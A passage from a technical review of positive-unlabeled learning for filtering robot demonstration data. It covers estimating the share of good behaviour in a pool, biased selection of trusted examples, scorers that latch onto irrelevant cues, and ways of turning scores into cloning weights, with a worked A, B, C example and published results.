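*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) instead takes the absolute value of the bad-class term. An estimate of −0.91 then counts as +0.91, so ordinary training moves it back towards zero without a special step. *A Unified Empirical Risk Minimization Framework for Flexible N-Tuples Weak Supervision* (2025) uses both clipping and the absolute value, and cites an argument for the absolute value, that clipping may discard useful information in negative terms. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026) finds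 that estimates with this kind of correction are biased but converge to the true risk at the same rate as the uncorrected estimate. *Collective Loss Function for Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (2020) argues that PU risks penalise bad examples too little, with or without a floor.

There is less evidence about robots. Xu and Denil tested the floor on a simulated arm that had to lift an object, using a PU scorer to detect states where a learned reward model was unreliable. With the floor, the policy performed about as well as one trained on the true reward, while without it the policy did about as well as those that used no PU learning. The pool was the robot's own continuing experience, so the result may not apply to a fixed set of recordings.

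Several methods that learn from fixed datasets omit the floor on the PU risk. *Discriminator-Guided Model-Based Offline Imitation Learning* (2022) and *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) both use the log-loss PU risk of Xu and colleagues without it. The second paper acknowledges that classifiers trained this way overfit easily and generates additional training data to compensate.

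Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023), in *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples*, include a maximum and report that it worked better for them than Kiryo and colleagues' reverse steps. But their printed formula applies the maximum to log-likelihoods, which have the opposite sign to losses. It therefore discards the bad-class term when the term is positive and keeps it when it is negative, the reverse of what a floor should do. Yang and Pajarinen (2025), in *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, print the same formula. If Yan and colleagues' code matches their formula, their comparison did not test a correct floor. Yan and colleagues also found that their PU technique contributed less to the final policy than either of the other two changes they made to Żołna and colleagues' method. The largest gain came from how they turned the scores into a policy.

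## The assumed share of good behaviour in the pool

The corrected scores in the A, B, C example were correct because η equalled the true share, 0.2. A user with a real pool does not know the true share. The trusted set and the pool together put an upper limit on it but don't determine it.

### Why many shares fit the same data

In the example, A, B and C make up 0.16, 0.24 and 0.60 of the pool, and good behaviour is 80 per cent A and 20 per cent B. Suppose only a tenth of the pool is good. Subtracting 0.1p from u leaves 0.08 of A, 0.22 of B and 0.60 of C, so bad behaviour would be about 9 per cent A, 24 per cent B and 67 per cent C. Both files are consistent with this. A share of zero also fits, because bad demonstrators could have produced everything in the pool. A share of 0.3 does not fit, because good demonstrators would then have contributed A pairs amounting to 0.24 of the pool, more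 than the 0.16 it contains.

The largest share that fits is

π_max = the smallest value of u(x)/p(x) over all x with p(x) > 0.

Here the ratio is 0.2 at A and 1.2 at B, so π_max is 0.2. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) gives the general case, in which a share of cπ₊ fits as well as π₊ for any c between 0 and 1, with the leftover good behaviour counted as bad.

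In the example, π_max equals the true share because bad demonstrators never produce A. The general condition, called irreducibility, is that bad behaviour is not itself a mixture containing the good distribution, so n cannot be written as βp + (1 − β)q for any distribution q and any β above zero. A region that contains only good behaviour guarantees this. *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proves that when the condition fails, π_max is too high by (1 − π₊)β. If bad demonstrators produced A 8 per cent of the time (and C correspondingly less), β would be 0.1 and π_max would rise to 0.28, while the true share would still be 0.2. The user could not detect the error, because checking the condition requires a sample of bad behaviour.

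Whether demonstrations satisfy the condition depends on what "good" means. If an action in a given state is either good or bad regardless of who took it, the two classes never overlap and the condition holds. If "good" means "recorded by the expert", the condition can easily fail for single state-action pairs, since a novice driver also holds the wheel straight on a straight road. It is more likely to hold for whole trajectories, because a novice is unlikely to take a thousand expert steps in a row.

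### Estimating the largest share

Most estimators target π_max. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) presents this as a convention of choosing the split that makes the two classes as different as possible, among all the splits that fit the data.

Some early methods needed a stronger condition. Elkan and Noto estimated their constant c by averaging the classifier's output over labelled examples, which is correct only if good and bad behaviour never overlap. In the A, B, C example, B pairs violate this condition, so even a perfect classifier would give a share of 0.24. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) describes a later remedy for such overestimates, a penalty that rules out any share for which ηp would exceed u somewhere, which brings the estimate in this example back to 0.2.

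Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, test a series of candidate shares. For each one, they subtract that much trusted behaviour from the pool and use a kernel, a formula for how similar two examples are, to measure how far the remainder is from being a valid distribution. This distance is zero up to π_max and then rises. In the example, it would be above zero at 0.3, where the remainder contains a negative amount of A. The estimate is the share at which the distance, or its slope, passes a threshold. They prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the size of the smaller dataset. Irreducibility alone does not guarantee any particular rate, so the proof requires a function, smooth in the sense the kernel defines, that stays at its minimum on bad behaviour and averages clearly higher on good behaviour.

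Kernels work poorly on images and other inputs with many dimensions. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, first reduce each example to one number, the score from a classifier trained to separate the trusted set from the pool. On held-out data, they then compute for each threshold

(share of pool accepted) / (share of trusted examples accepted)

and take the smallest value, with an allowance for thresholds that accept too few examples to be reliable. In the A, B, C example, a threshold that accepts only A gives 0.16/0.8 = 0.2, and one that accepts A and B gives 0.40/1 = 0.4. The scores need not be calibrated. There only has to be some threshold above which nearly everything is good, and any bad examples above it push the estimate up.

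Garg and colleagues compared methods for estimating the share of positives in the pool, using standard datasets where the true share was 0.5. On photographs sorted into two groups of categories, the kernel method was off by 0.168 on average and their threshold method by 0.091. On photographs of dogs and cats the errors were 0.331 and 0.176, while on handwritten ones and sevens both were about 0.02. These results favour the threshold method because Garg and colleagues used true labels to decide when to stop training its classifier. If training continues too long, the classifier memorises the pool and the estimates get much worse.

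Their full algorithm avoids this by alternating between estimating the share and retraining the classifier. Before each retraining, it removes the highest-scoring examples, up to the estimated fraction of the pool, from those it treats as bad. This cut the estimation errors on the two photograph tasks to 0.026 and 0.078. Where the estimate was good, not knowing the share did not reduce accuracy. On the first photograph task, the classifier was 82.7 per cent accurate, against 82.3 per cent for a version given the true share. With a simpler network, the estimate was off by 0.225, and accuracy was 64.2 per cent, against 66.9 per cent with the true share.

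A small trusted set makes the share of good behaviour harder to estimate. With the threshold that accepts only A, a very large pool and 20 independent held-out trusted examples, the estimate of 0.2 could be off by up to about 0.08 in either direction, according to Garg and colleagues' error bound at 90 per cent confidence. Those 20 examples can't also be used to train the scorer.

Later work has mostly tried to relax or replace irreducibility. Yao and colleagues count the few bad examples in the region that looks most like good behaviour as good, which guarantees the condition but introduces a small error of a known kind. In their illustration, the true share is 0.5, ordinary estimators return 0.7 and theirs returns 0.51. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) gives a weaker condition and a procedure that removes the bias from any existing estimator when that condition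 holds. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) assumes conditional independence between features, which makes the share a root of a quadratic equation. This assumption looks hard to justify for robot data if the features are the state and the action, since good behaviour consists largely of choosing actions that suit the state.

None of these methods gets the share from the two files alone. All shares up to π_max fit the files equally well, so choosing one requires an assumption about bad behaviour or additional data. *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data* (Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre, 2025) addresses a related case, in which the pool and the trusted examples come from populations with different shares. Its estimator has an explicit formula and a computable error bound. Pan and colleagues use the record of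 who gave each demonstration. They start each demonstrator's share at a random value between 0.1 and 0.9, train a scorer, reset each share to the fraction of that person's pairs scoring above 0.5, and repeat.

The most direct way to get extra information is to have a person watch a random sample of the pool. If 20 of 100 sampled trajectories are good, the estimated share is 0.2, with a standard error of 0.04. This works badly when good behaviour is rare. If 3 of 1,003 trajectories are good, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about three times in four.

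### What a wrong value does to the scores

The table gives the best possible scores, ηp/u, for three values of η, without the non-negative correction.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.1 (half the true share) | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0 |
| η = 0.2 (correct) | 1 | 0.167 | 0 |
| η = 0.4 (twice the true share) | runs to 1 | 0.333 | 0 |

Halving η halves every score. A rule that keeps everything above 0.6 would select all the A pairs at the correct setting and nothing at η = 0.1. Weighted cloning of the pool is less sensitive to η if the weight is the score itself, because halving every weight leaves the best policy unchanged. But if the trusted set enters the same loss with a fixed weight of 1, halving η halves the pool's weight relative to the trusted set. Weights that are not proportional to the score are more sensitive to η. With a weight of 1/(1 − d) and scores capped at 0.9, an A pair counts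 about eight times as much as a B pair at the correct setting and less than twice as much at η = 0.1.

At η = 0.4 the ratio ηp/u at A is 2, and the loss there is

−0.32 log d + 0.16 log(1 − d),

which falls without limit as d approaches 1. The order A, B, C survives, but B's score has doubled while A's had no room to rise, so an A now counts three times as much as a B instead of six.

The non-negative correction stops the loss from falling without limit, but it can lose the correct ordering of the scores. The floor applies to the bad-class term as a whole, so the negative contribution at A can offset a penalty at B. With η = 0.4, the floored loss gets arbitrarily close to zero when A and B both score nearly 1, although five in six B pairs are bad. Together, A and B make up 40 per cent of the pool, the share the user assumed to be good.

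The user cannot detect the mistake from the scores either. As long as η is no larger than π_max, the average of ηp/u over the pool is exactly η. A user who assumes that a tenth of the pool is good will get scores averaging 0.1, and one who assumes a fifth will get 0.2.

With finite data, a wrong η can also damage the ranking. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* varied the assumed share from a quarter of the true value to four times it, and measured how well the scores put good examples at the top. Performance held up across most of the range and fell most when the share was far too low. This fits the loss function. As η shrinks, the trusted examples count for less, and so does the correction for treating good pool examples as bad, so the scorer comes closer to rating the whole pool as bad.

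Using only the order still requires a share, because someone has to decide how much of the ranking to keep. In the A, B, C example, keeping the top 10 per cent selects only A but leaves some of A out, while keeping the top 40 per cent gives a selection that is half bad. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) trains a scorer for one chosen part of the ranking, and also takes the true share as known or estimates it separately.

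### Varying the share on a simulated robot arm

Xu and Denil tested several values of η in adversarial imitation, on the simulated arm that has to lift an object. The scorer learned from 50 expert trajectories, and its pool was the learner's own experience. After the policy converged, they measured the scorer's average output on held-out expert demonstrations and held-out failed attempts. With a low η it classed both sets as failures, and with a high η it classed both as successes. With η at 0.5 it classed both correctly, and the policy performed better than with any other value they tested.

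This roughly matches the arithmetic. At η = 0.05, even the A pairs score only 0.25, so a cutoff of 0.5 rejects every pair, although their ranking is unchanged. At a very high η, bad pairs also score near 1. In both cases the policy learns poorly because the scorer's output, and therefore the reward, is nearly the same everywhere.

Setting η to 0.5 also worked best in a second experiment on the same task, in which the scorer switched off a learned reward wherever d was 0.5 or less. Xu and Denil did not measure the true share in either experiment, and it drifts as the policy improves. Their results show that η needs tuning, but not that the best value was the true one. They note that the best value depends on the task and the number of demonstrations. A learner limited to recordings could not tune η this way. They also report that the fraction of the learner's attempts classed as successful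 ended up close to η, and take this as a sign that the scorer was right, but this is weak evidence because the loss pushes that fraction towards η whatever the true share is.

### A published setting that was far too high

Xu and colleagues set η to 0.5 for every dataset. In the Hopper pool described earlier, good pairs made up about 29 per cent. Their "exp-rand-30" pool for the HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, mixed 3 expert trajectories of 1,000 steps with 1,000 random ones. That is 3,000 good pairs out of 1,002,999, or 0.3 per cent, so η was about 167 times too large. The figures in the next four paragraphs are calculated from these published settings and are not measurements reported by Xu and colleagues.

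Consider pairs that only the expert produces. There u is 0.003p, and the loss per unit of p is

−0.5 log d + 0.497 log(1 − d).

This is −1.09 at a score of 0.9, −2.28 at 0.99 and −3.43 at 0.999, and it keeps falling. The same happens wherever ηp exceeds u, which in this pool means any pair at least about twice as common in expert behaviour as in random behaviour. Because random pairs outnumber expert ones by more than 300 to 1, a pair just over that threshold has a 0.6 per cent chance of being good. Its score should therefore be 0.006, but the loss drives the score to 1.

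Xu and colleagues clip the scorer's output to the range from 0.1 to 0.9. They say they do this because the derivation of their weights needs continuous functions, and the weight of a pool pair, 1/(1 − d), grows without limit as d approaches 1. But clipping also makes the effect of a wrong η harder to see. Training no longer diverges, since the loss can't go below about −1.1 at any of these pairs. Pairs that are certainly good score 0.9 and clearly random ones score 0.1, as they would with the correct η. Only the pairs in between score differently. For example, a pair with a 0.6 per cent chance of being good scores 0.9 when it should score 0.1.

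The problem would still be detectable from the value of the loss. If all expert pairs score 0.9 and all random pairs score 0.1, the estimated bad-class term is about −1.04, but the true term cannot be negative.

Xu and colleagues use no floor, which probably helped here. With these clipped scores, a scorer would have to give 0.9 to about 48 per cent of the pool, or some 477,000 pairs, to keep the bad-class term from going negative. At most 3,000 of those pairs are good.

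The policy still scored 43.9, compared with 24.8 for cloning the trusted set and 2.2 for cloning the pool. A likely reason is that random and expert running have so little in common that few pairs fall in between. In two tests on HalfCheetah pools whose quality varied more gradually, the method did worse than cloning the whole pool, scoring 29.0 against 36.8 and 27.8 against 33.0. The wrong η may have contributed, but the trusted sets had only two trajectories in the first test and one in the second, which could explain the results by itself.

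### When the setting hardly matters

Yan and colleagues found that their results barely changed when they raised or lowered η from its default of 0.2. Their four locomotion pools combined 40 expert trajectories with about a million random steps, so good pairs made up roughly 4 per cent and the default was about five times too high.

In their method η affects only a preliminary scorer, whose job is to rank whole trajectories. The lowest-ranked 80 per cent become labelled bad examples, and in these tests a second scorer then trained on them with an ordinary two-class loss that contains no η. A wrong η that rescales the preliminary scores without reordering the trajectories therefore has no effect on the policy. There was also room for error in the ranking, because about 96 per cent of the pool was bad and the method needed to find only 80 per cent. (The printed loss for the preliminary scorer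 has the misplaced maximum discussed earlier, so the test may say little about η in a correctly floored loss.)

This is compatible with what Xu and Denil found, because they used the scores' numerical values. In one experiment the score set the size of the reward, and in the other a fixed threshold of 0.5 determined whether the policy received any reward.

Yan and colleagues' 80 per cent cut also assumes something about the share of good behaviour, though more loosely. It is safe while good behaviour is rare. If half the pool were good, labelling the lowest-ranked 80 per cent as bad would mislabel at least three in five of the good trajectories, even with a perfect ranking.

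## Trusted examples that do not represent all good behaviour

A wrong value of η rescales the ideal scores without changing their order, but an unrepresentative trusted set can reverse that order, because the scorer learns to recognise the particular kind of good behaviour chosen for the set.

### The random-selection assumption

Let e(x) be the chance that a good example x ends up in the trusted set, and let c be the average of e(x) over all good examples. The random-selection assumption is that e(x) = c for every good x. Its standard name, used in Bekker and Davis's (2018) survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data*, is Selected Completely At Random (SCAR). A curator who picks the 20 tidiest good recordings, instead of drawing 20 at random, violates it. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* calls the assumption strong and usually unrealistic.

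In general, trusted examples have the density q(x) = p(x) · e(x)/c. The PU risk then averages over q where its derivation needs p, and the best possible score becomes

ηq/u = (ηp/u) · e(x)/c.

If η is correct, the first factor is the true probability that a pool example at x is good. The second is above 1 for kinds of good behaviour that are too common in the trusted set and below 1 for kinds that are too rare.

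In the A, B, C example, A might be a difficult grasp that only good demonstrators manage, and B might be an easy reach across the table. A curator who prefers uneventful recordings might fill the trusted set mostly with B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour, p | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Trusted set, q | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Pool, u | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| True chance of being good | 1 | 0.167 | 0 |
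| Score with η = 0.2, ηq/u | 0.25 | 0.667 | 0 |

The mostly bad kind, B, now scores higher than the purely good kind, A, even though η is exactly right. Keeping every pair that scores above 0.5 selects only B pairs, five in six of which are bad. Four in five pairs in the whole pool are bad, so this filter is slightly worse than choosing at random. Changing η cannot fix the ranking, because it multiplies both scores by the same factor. The uncorrected loss gives the same wrong ranking, with scores of 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B.

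Only a strong bias does this. Here a good B pair is 16 times as likely to be chosen as a good A pair, and any ratio below 6 would leave the order unchanged. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* similarly proves that its own method's accuracy stays close to the ideal if q/p is close to 1 everywhere and some region contains almost only good examples.

More data do not remove the error. A larger pool gives a better estimate of u, and more trusted examples chosen in the same way give a better estimate of q, so the scores settle more firmly on 0.25 and 0.667. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PUe*, bound the error of the ordinary PU risk estimate under biased selection. Their bound has one part that shrinks as the data grow and another equal to

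2π₊ · L_max · n_u/(n_u + n₊),

where L_max is the largest possible loss on one example. With a true share of 0.2 and a large pool, this second part is about 0.4 times L_max, however much data there is. It is an upper limit, so the actual error may be much smaller.

Inspecting the two files does not reveal the problem either. The ratio u/q is 0.8 at A and 0.3 at B, so a method that estimates the largest possible share returns 0.3 instead of 0.2. With η set to 0.3, B scores 1 and A scores 0.375. A representative trusted set and a pool that is 30 per cent good would have produced exactly the same files. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) covers testing for random selection, but this example shows that any such test needs an assumption from outside the data.

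The reversal also depends on overlap between good and bad behaviour. If bad demonstrators never produced B, every B pair would be good, and ranking B pairs first would do no harm. More generally, if no example can be both good and bad, the ideal score of every bad example is zero, whatever the bias. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* analyses this case for a learner that picks the rule accepting every trusted example and as few pool examples as possible. If some good behaviour appears in the trusted set at only a quarter of its natural rate, the learner needs about four times as many trusted examples but no additional pool data. If that behaviour never appears in the trusted set, no number of trusted examples is enough.

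### How demonstrations break the assumption

Xu and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of this last kind, in which the trusted set contains only the later parts of expert trajectories, while the pool contains expert openings mixed with non-expert behaviour. Good and bad openings both happen near the starting state, so they look similar to each other and very different from the trusted examples. Since q is zero near the starting state, the ideal score is zero for both. This could easily happen in practice if someone starts saving recordings only when a robot touches an object.

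Xu and colleagues address this by giving the scorer an extra input, log π(a|s), the log-probability that the policy being trained gives to the recorded action. This helps if the policy already gives good openings a higher probability than bad ones, but a policy that has seen expert openings only in the mixed pool may not do so. Another option is to score an opening by where it leads.

Curators introduce bias when they choose trusted examples by a visible sign of quality. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) points out that people tend to label examples that are easy to obtain or obviously good. In robot data, those are often short, smooth episodes, such as the clean subset in *Dexora*. These episodes contain few recoveries, so nearly all the recoveries in a scorer's training data are in the unlabelled pool.

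Selecting trusted examples by return can have a similar effect. Wang, McCarthy and colleagues trusted high-return episodes, which probably came mostly from easy starts and so left out much of what the expert did from hard ones. This did no visible damage on the pushing task, where their filter made no mistakes.

A trusted set from a single operator is biased towards that operator's habits, such as lifting a pot by the left handle when some other demonstrators use the right. It is also biased towards the other conditions of the session, including the lighting, the camera angle and the arm's starting position.

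### Scoring by irrelevant cues

Suppose 20 per cent of the pool is good, and operators recorded the whole trusted set and 20 per cent of the pool, including both good and bad demonstrations, in morning light. A rule that accepts skilled behaviour and a rule that accepts morning light would both accept all of the trusted set and 20 per cent of the pool, so they have the same PU risk and the same uncorrected loss. Which rule a network learns depends on which is easier to learn, and brightness is usually easier to detect than skill.

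If only a tenth of the pool has morning light, light separates the trusted set from the pool better than skill does, and both the uncorrected loss and the PU risk without a floor are lower for the light rule than for the skill rule. The problem grows as the quality of the pool improves, because skill then separates the pool from the trusted set less well.

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) found scorers using such cues in adversarial imitation from camera images. They collected 100 human demonstrations for each of several tasks with simulated robot arms. Standard adversarial imitation failed on four tasks where they had not deliberately added a misleading cue. They suspect the scorer had picked up less obvious cues, such as the positions of other objects in the demonstrations. In another test, they changed the gripper from light to dark in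 the expert's recordings to imitate how wear changes a real robot's appearance. Performance on a lifting task fell, even though they randomly distorted the scorer's images during training.

Xu and Denil tested whether PU learning resists this kind of cue. On their lifting task, they changed the shapes of the distractor objects, which the arm is supposed to leave alone, between the recordings used to train the scorer and the environment where the policy learned. The distractors alone were therefore enough to distinguish the two sources. Methods with a floored PU loss did better than counterparts that treated all the policy's experience as bad, both in adversarial imitation and when the scorer switched off an unreliable learned reward. In the second setting, the policy stayed close to optimal.

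The floor probably explains this. A scorer that uses only the distractors separates the trusted set from the pool as completely as one that has memorised both, so the reverse steps raise some of the pool's scores. No pool example has the trusted shapes, so the scorer must rely on some other resemblance, which may be the arm's behaviour.

This protection is weaker against the morning light. If a cue appears in about a fraction η of the pool, the scorer can accept the expected share using the cue alone, without learning anything about skill, and the floor never takes effect. The distractor test did not cover that case. It also used the policy's own growing experience as the pool, and Xu and Denil randomly distorted the images for all their scorers, so the result shows only that the PU loss can help with a cue that is missing from the pool.

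### Scorers that ignore the action

A scorer can also fail to use the most important part of its input. Wang, McCarthy and colleagues found that when they fed raw states and actions into a network together, the action had almost no effect on the output, because the state usually has many more dimensions. In a common version of the simulated Humanoid, the state has 376 numbers and the action has 17.

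If the scorer uses only the state, its ideal score is ηq(s)/u(s), which measures how typical the state is of the trusted set, regardless of what the demonstrator did there. Weighted cloning with such scores can completely fail to filter out bad actions. If the 70 clumsy grips and 30 sound ones in the earlier example all get the same weight, high or low, a flexible policy still uses the clumsy grip 70 per cent of the time.

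To prevent this, Wang, McCarthy and colleagues first compress the state with an encoder, a small network that outputs fewer numbers than it takes in, and then combine the result with the action. They also create artificial bad examples by pairing states with actions from other moments, from the other file or from a random generator. In many of these pairs, the state and the action each look normal and only the combination is wrong, so the scorer has to use both. The method assumes that mismatched pairs are bad, but some will be fine by chance, especially where many actions work. Many others will be so absurd that learning to reject them may not teach the scorer to reject a novice's plausible mistakes.

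### Modelling the chance of selection

If the user knows e(x), reweighting the trusted set removes the bias. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis call e(x) the propensity score, a term from causal inference. A trusted example with e(x) = 0.1 represents ten good examples, nine of which are still in the pool. In the PU risk, each trusted example gets the weight c/e(x). In the A, B, C example, the weights are 4 for A and 0.25 for B, which turn the trusted proportions of 0.2 and 0.8 back into 0.8 and 0.2.

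The weighting adds noise. Out of 20 trusted pairs, only about four would be A, and those four would carry 80 per cent of the total weight, so the weighted set would be only about as informative as six representative examples.

Usually the user has to estimate e(x), and the pool and trusted set alone do not determine it. If a kind of behaviour is common in the pool and rare in the trusted set, it may be bad, or it may be good but seldom chosen. Bekker and colleagues therefore assume that e depends on only some attributes of an example. If a curator favoured one of two camera stations but chose at random among the good recordings from each, the ordinary method would work within each station. Splitting the data like this requires enough trusted examples in every group, and the number of groups multiplies with each attribute added. It also fails for continuous attributes such as smoothness.

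For those cases they train two models in alternation, one for the probability f that an example is good and one for e. They apply this to trusted examples drawn from the pool itself. At each round, an example that is still unlabelled counts as good with probability

f(1 − e)/(1 − fe).

With f = 0.5 and e = 0.8, this probability is about 0.17, because a good example of that kind would probably have been chosen already. With e = 0.1, it is 0.47. Both models then train on the new probabilities.

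Underestimating e causes more bias than overestimating it by the same factor. The bias from each good example is proportional to 1 − e/ê, where ê is the estimate. This expression equals 0.5 when the estimate is twice the true value and −1 when it is half the true value. *PUe* reports that the alternating method can produce estimates that are too low, so it rescales the weights to add up to 1 and penalises networks whose estimates are too extreme. With deliberately uneven labelling of handwritten digits, these weights raised the accuracy of Kiryo and colleagues' method from 87.8 to 92.5 per cent. The gains were 0.9 points on small photographs and 0.2 on Alzheimer's data, both smaller than the variation between runs. *PUe* also acknowledges that estimated propensities cannot be completely free of bias.

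Other methods assume a particular relation between quality and selection. Kato, Teshima and Honda (2019), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias*, aim only to rank examples correctly by how likely they are to be good. They assume that examples more likely to be good are also more likely to be in the trusted set. Bekker and Davis describe a related condition, the probabilistic gap, in which good examples that resemble bad ones are less likely to be labelled. They prove that this condition preserves the ranking. A curator who picks obvious displays of skill satisfies both conditions, but one who picks easy, uneventful stretches violates them, as in the A, B, C example.

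Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues estimate the propensity score e itself in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data*. According to *PUe*, their method requires either that good and bad behaviour never overlap or that the chance of selection rises linearly with the probability that the behaviour is good.

Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) avoid such assumptions in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* by requiring a confidence for each trusted example, meaning the probability that an example with those features is good. A classifier trained to separate the trusted set from the pool estimates the probability that such an example is labelled, and dividing this by the confidence gives e(x). The ideal ranking is correct as long as the confidences are in the right order. But every kind of good behaviour must have some chance of being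 selected, so the method cannot help with missing openings.

The confidences may also be hard to get for demonstrations. In the A, B, C example, the correct confidences are 1 for A and 0.167 for B. A rater who has just watched a skilled operator make a B movement has to judge how often that movement is good across all operators. If the rater answers 1 for every trusted example, the method ranks A and B equal, which is better than reversing their order.

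*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* deals with good behaviour that has changed since the trusted set was recorded. It uses an old pool, where the trusted set represents the good behaviour, and a new pool, where it doesn't. A first scorer finds the bad behaviour in the old pool, and a second learns which behaviour in the new pool differs from that bad behaviour. This works even if the old and new good behaviour have nothing in common, provided that the bad behaviour is the same in both pools and the user knows the true share of good behaviour in each. A new operator with a different technique might meet these conditions, but a new camera would not, because it changes the bad recordings too.

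*PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026) cleans the data with clustering, which takes little compute. For demonstrations, clustering would help only if the clusters correspond to quality, but in the pot-lifting data some corresponded to style.

*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* notes that methods built for biased selection are less efficient than simpler ones when selection is random.

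### Changing the inputs or the trusted set

Removing a cue from the input prevents the scorer from using it. A scorer that receives only joint angles and object positions cannot respond to lighting, though it can still respond to starting positions. This approach assumes that the user knows which inputs carry no information about quality. An encoder that learns its own compression may instead keep the brightness and discard a small slip of the gripper.

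Data augmentation randomly changes the cue instead. Xu and Denil varied brightness, contrast and saturation, cropped and flipped the images, and added noise. Their ordinary adversarial baseline did not work on the harder manipulation tasks without augmentation. Augmentation works for cues that the user can think of and imitate, and it assumes that the change does not affect the quality of the behaviour. Flipping an image, for example, would be wrong for a task where left and right matter.

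Żołna, Reed and colleagues argue that augmentation and general regularisation are not enough when a cue differs systematically between the two sources. Strong regularisation can make the problem worse if the irrelevant cue is easier to learn. Their method uses the first frames of each episode, when the robot has hardly begun the task. Any difference between the expert's first frames and the learner's must be irrelevant, so training penalises the scorer whenever it distinguishes them at least as well as chance. With this constraint and a rule that ends the learner's episodes early, the policy reached expert level on all four tasks where standard adversarial imitation had failed. It did better than the expert in the test with the dark gripper.

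The same idea could apply to the first frames of trusted and pool recordings, if those frames contain no sign of quality. That would be a bad assumption for the Hopper, because a random policy starts to fall almost at once. The method also misses cues that appear only later in an episode.

A varied trusted set addresses the cause of the problem. If operators record half of the trusted examples in afternoon light, a rule that accepts only morning light rejects half of them. One version of the method in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) relies on expert demonstrations from several settings to separate the features that matter from those that merely happen to accompany the expert's behaviour.

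When choosing trusted examples, a team can deliberately vary the operator, lighting, starting position and stage of the task, but it can only vary the conditions it thinks of. Taking equal numbers of examples from every condition won't match the proportions in the pool, but it does give every condition some chance of selection, which reweighting requires.

The random-selection assumption holds by design if whoever estimates the share of good recordings watches a random sample of the pool and puts every good recording from it in the trusted set. If the true share is 0.2, watching 100 recordings yields about 20 trusted recordings and about 80 labelled bad, which is enough to try an ordinary two-class classifier as well.

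## Turning scores into a policy by weighting

Even with a representative trusted set and an accurate scorer, the user has to decide how the scores should affect the policy. The simplest rule is to clone every pair that scores above a threshold and ignore the rest. Another is to clone the whole pool but give each pair a weight that rises with its score. The user can also treat the score as a reward and apply reinforcement learning to the recordings.

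### Thresholds and continuous weights

In the A, B, C example, the pool is 16 per cent A, 24 per cent B and 60 per cent C, while good behaviour is 80 per cent A and 20 per cent B. The table shows the share of cloning weight each kind of pair receives under five rules, calculated from the ideal scores with η set correctly.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone the whole pool equally | 16% | 24% | 60% |
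| Clone only pairs scoring above 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clone only pairs scoring above 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Weight each pair by its score, d | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Weight each pair by 1/(1 − d), with d kept between 0.1 and 0.9 | 63% | 11% | 26% |

Neither threshold gets the proportions right. The high threshold removes B altogether, so if B is an easy reach across the table, the policy gets no data on reaching. The low one includes every B pair at full weight, although only one in six came from a good demonstrator. Weighting by the ideal score, ηp/u, reproduces good behaviour exactly, because multiplying the pool's density u by that score gives ηp.

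That argument holds only if scores are accurate near zero, which is hard to achieve when good behaviour is rare. The HalfCheetah pool described earlier has 3,000 expert pairs and 999,999 random ones. If a scorer gives the random pairs 0.01 on average instead of 0, their total weight is about 10,000, while the expert pairs can contribute at most 3,000. A threshold of 0.5 would remove nearly all the random pairs. Thresholding needs only a ranking with a reasonable cutoff, so it suits a pool with a few clearly good recordings among many clearly bad ones.

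Weights can also come from the policy itself, without any trusted set. A method by Sasaki and Yamashina weights each recorded action by the probability that a previously cloned policy gives it. In the earlier example with 70 clumsy grips and 30 sound ones, the weights would be 0.7 and 0.3, and the new policy would use the clumsy grip 84 per cent of the time. The method therefore strengthens whatever most demonstrators did, which helps only when most of them were good. Xu and colleagues tested it as a baseline, and it usually scored below plain cloning of the pool.

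### Weighting by a density ratio

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfection*, get weights proportional to the ideal score without an assumed share. They train an ordinary classifier, c, to separate the trusted set from the union of the trusted set and the pool. If the union has density v(x), the ideal classifier and the weight they take from it are

c = p/(p + v) and w = c/(1 − c) = p/v.

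They then clone the union with these weights. Since v multiplied by p/v is p, the policy learns as if all the data came from the expert. This is importance sampling, which reweights a sample from one distribution to stand in for a sample from another. The method uses the uncorrected loss and the conversion g/(1 − g) from the earlier section on that loss. The assumed share doesn't affect the best policy because it only multiplies every weight by the same constant.

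Including the trusted set in the union also limits the weights. If trusted pairs make up a tenth of the union, v is at least 0.1p everywhere, so no ideal weight exceeds 10. But if the trusted set was chosen in a way that gives it density q instead of p, the weighted data reproduce q, including any pairs it omits or over-represents.

Li and colleagues also analyse how much the pool can help. They measure the imitation gap, the difference between the expert's expected return and the learner's. With |S| possible states, episodes of H steps and N_E trusted trajectories, the gap from cloning the trusted set alone is at most of order

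|S|H²/N_E.

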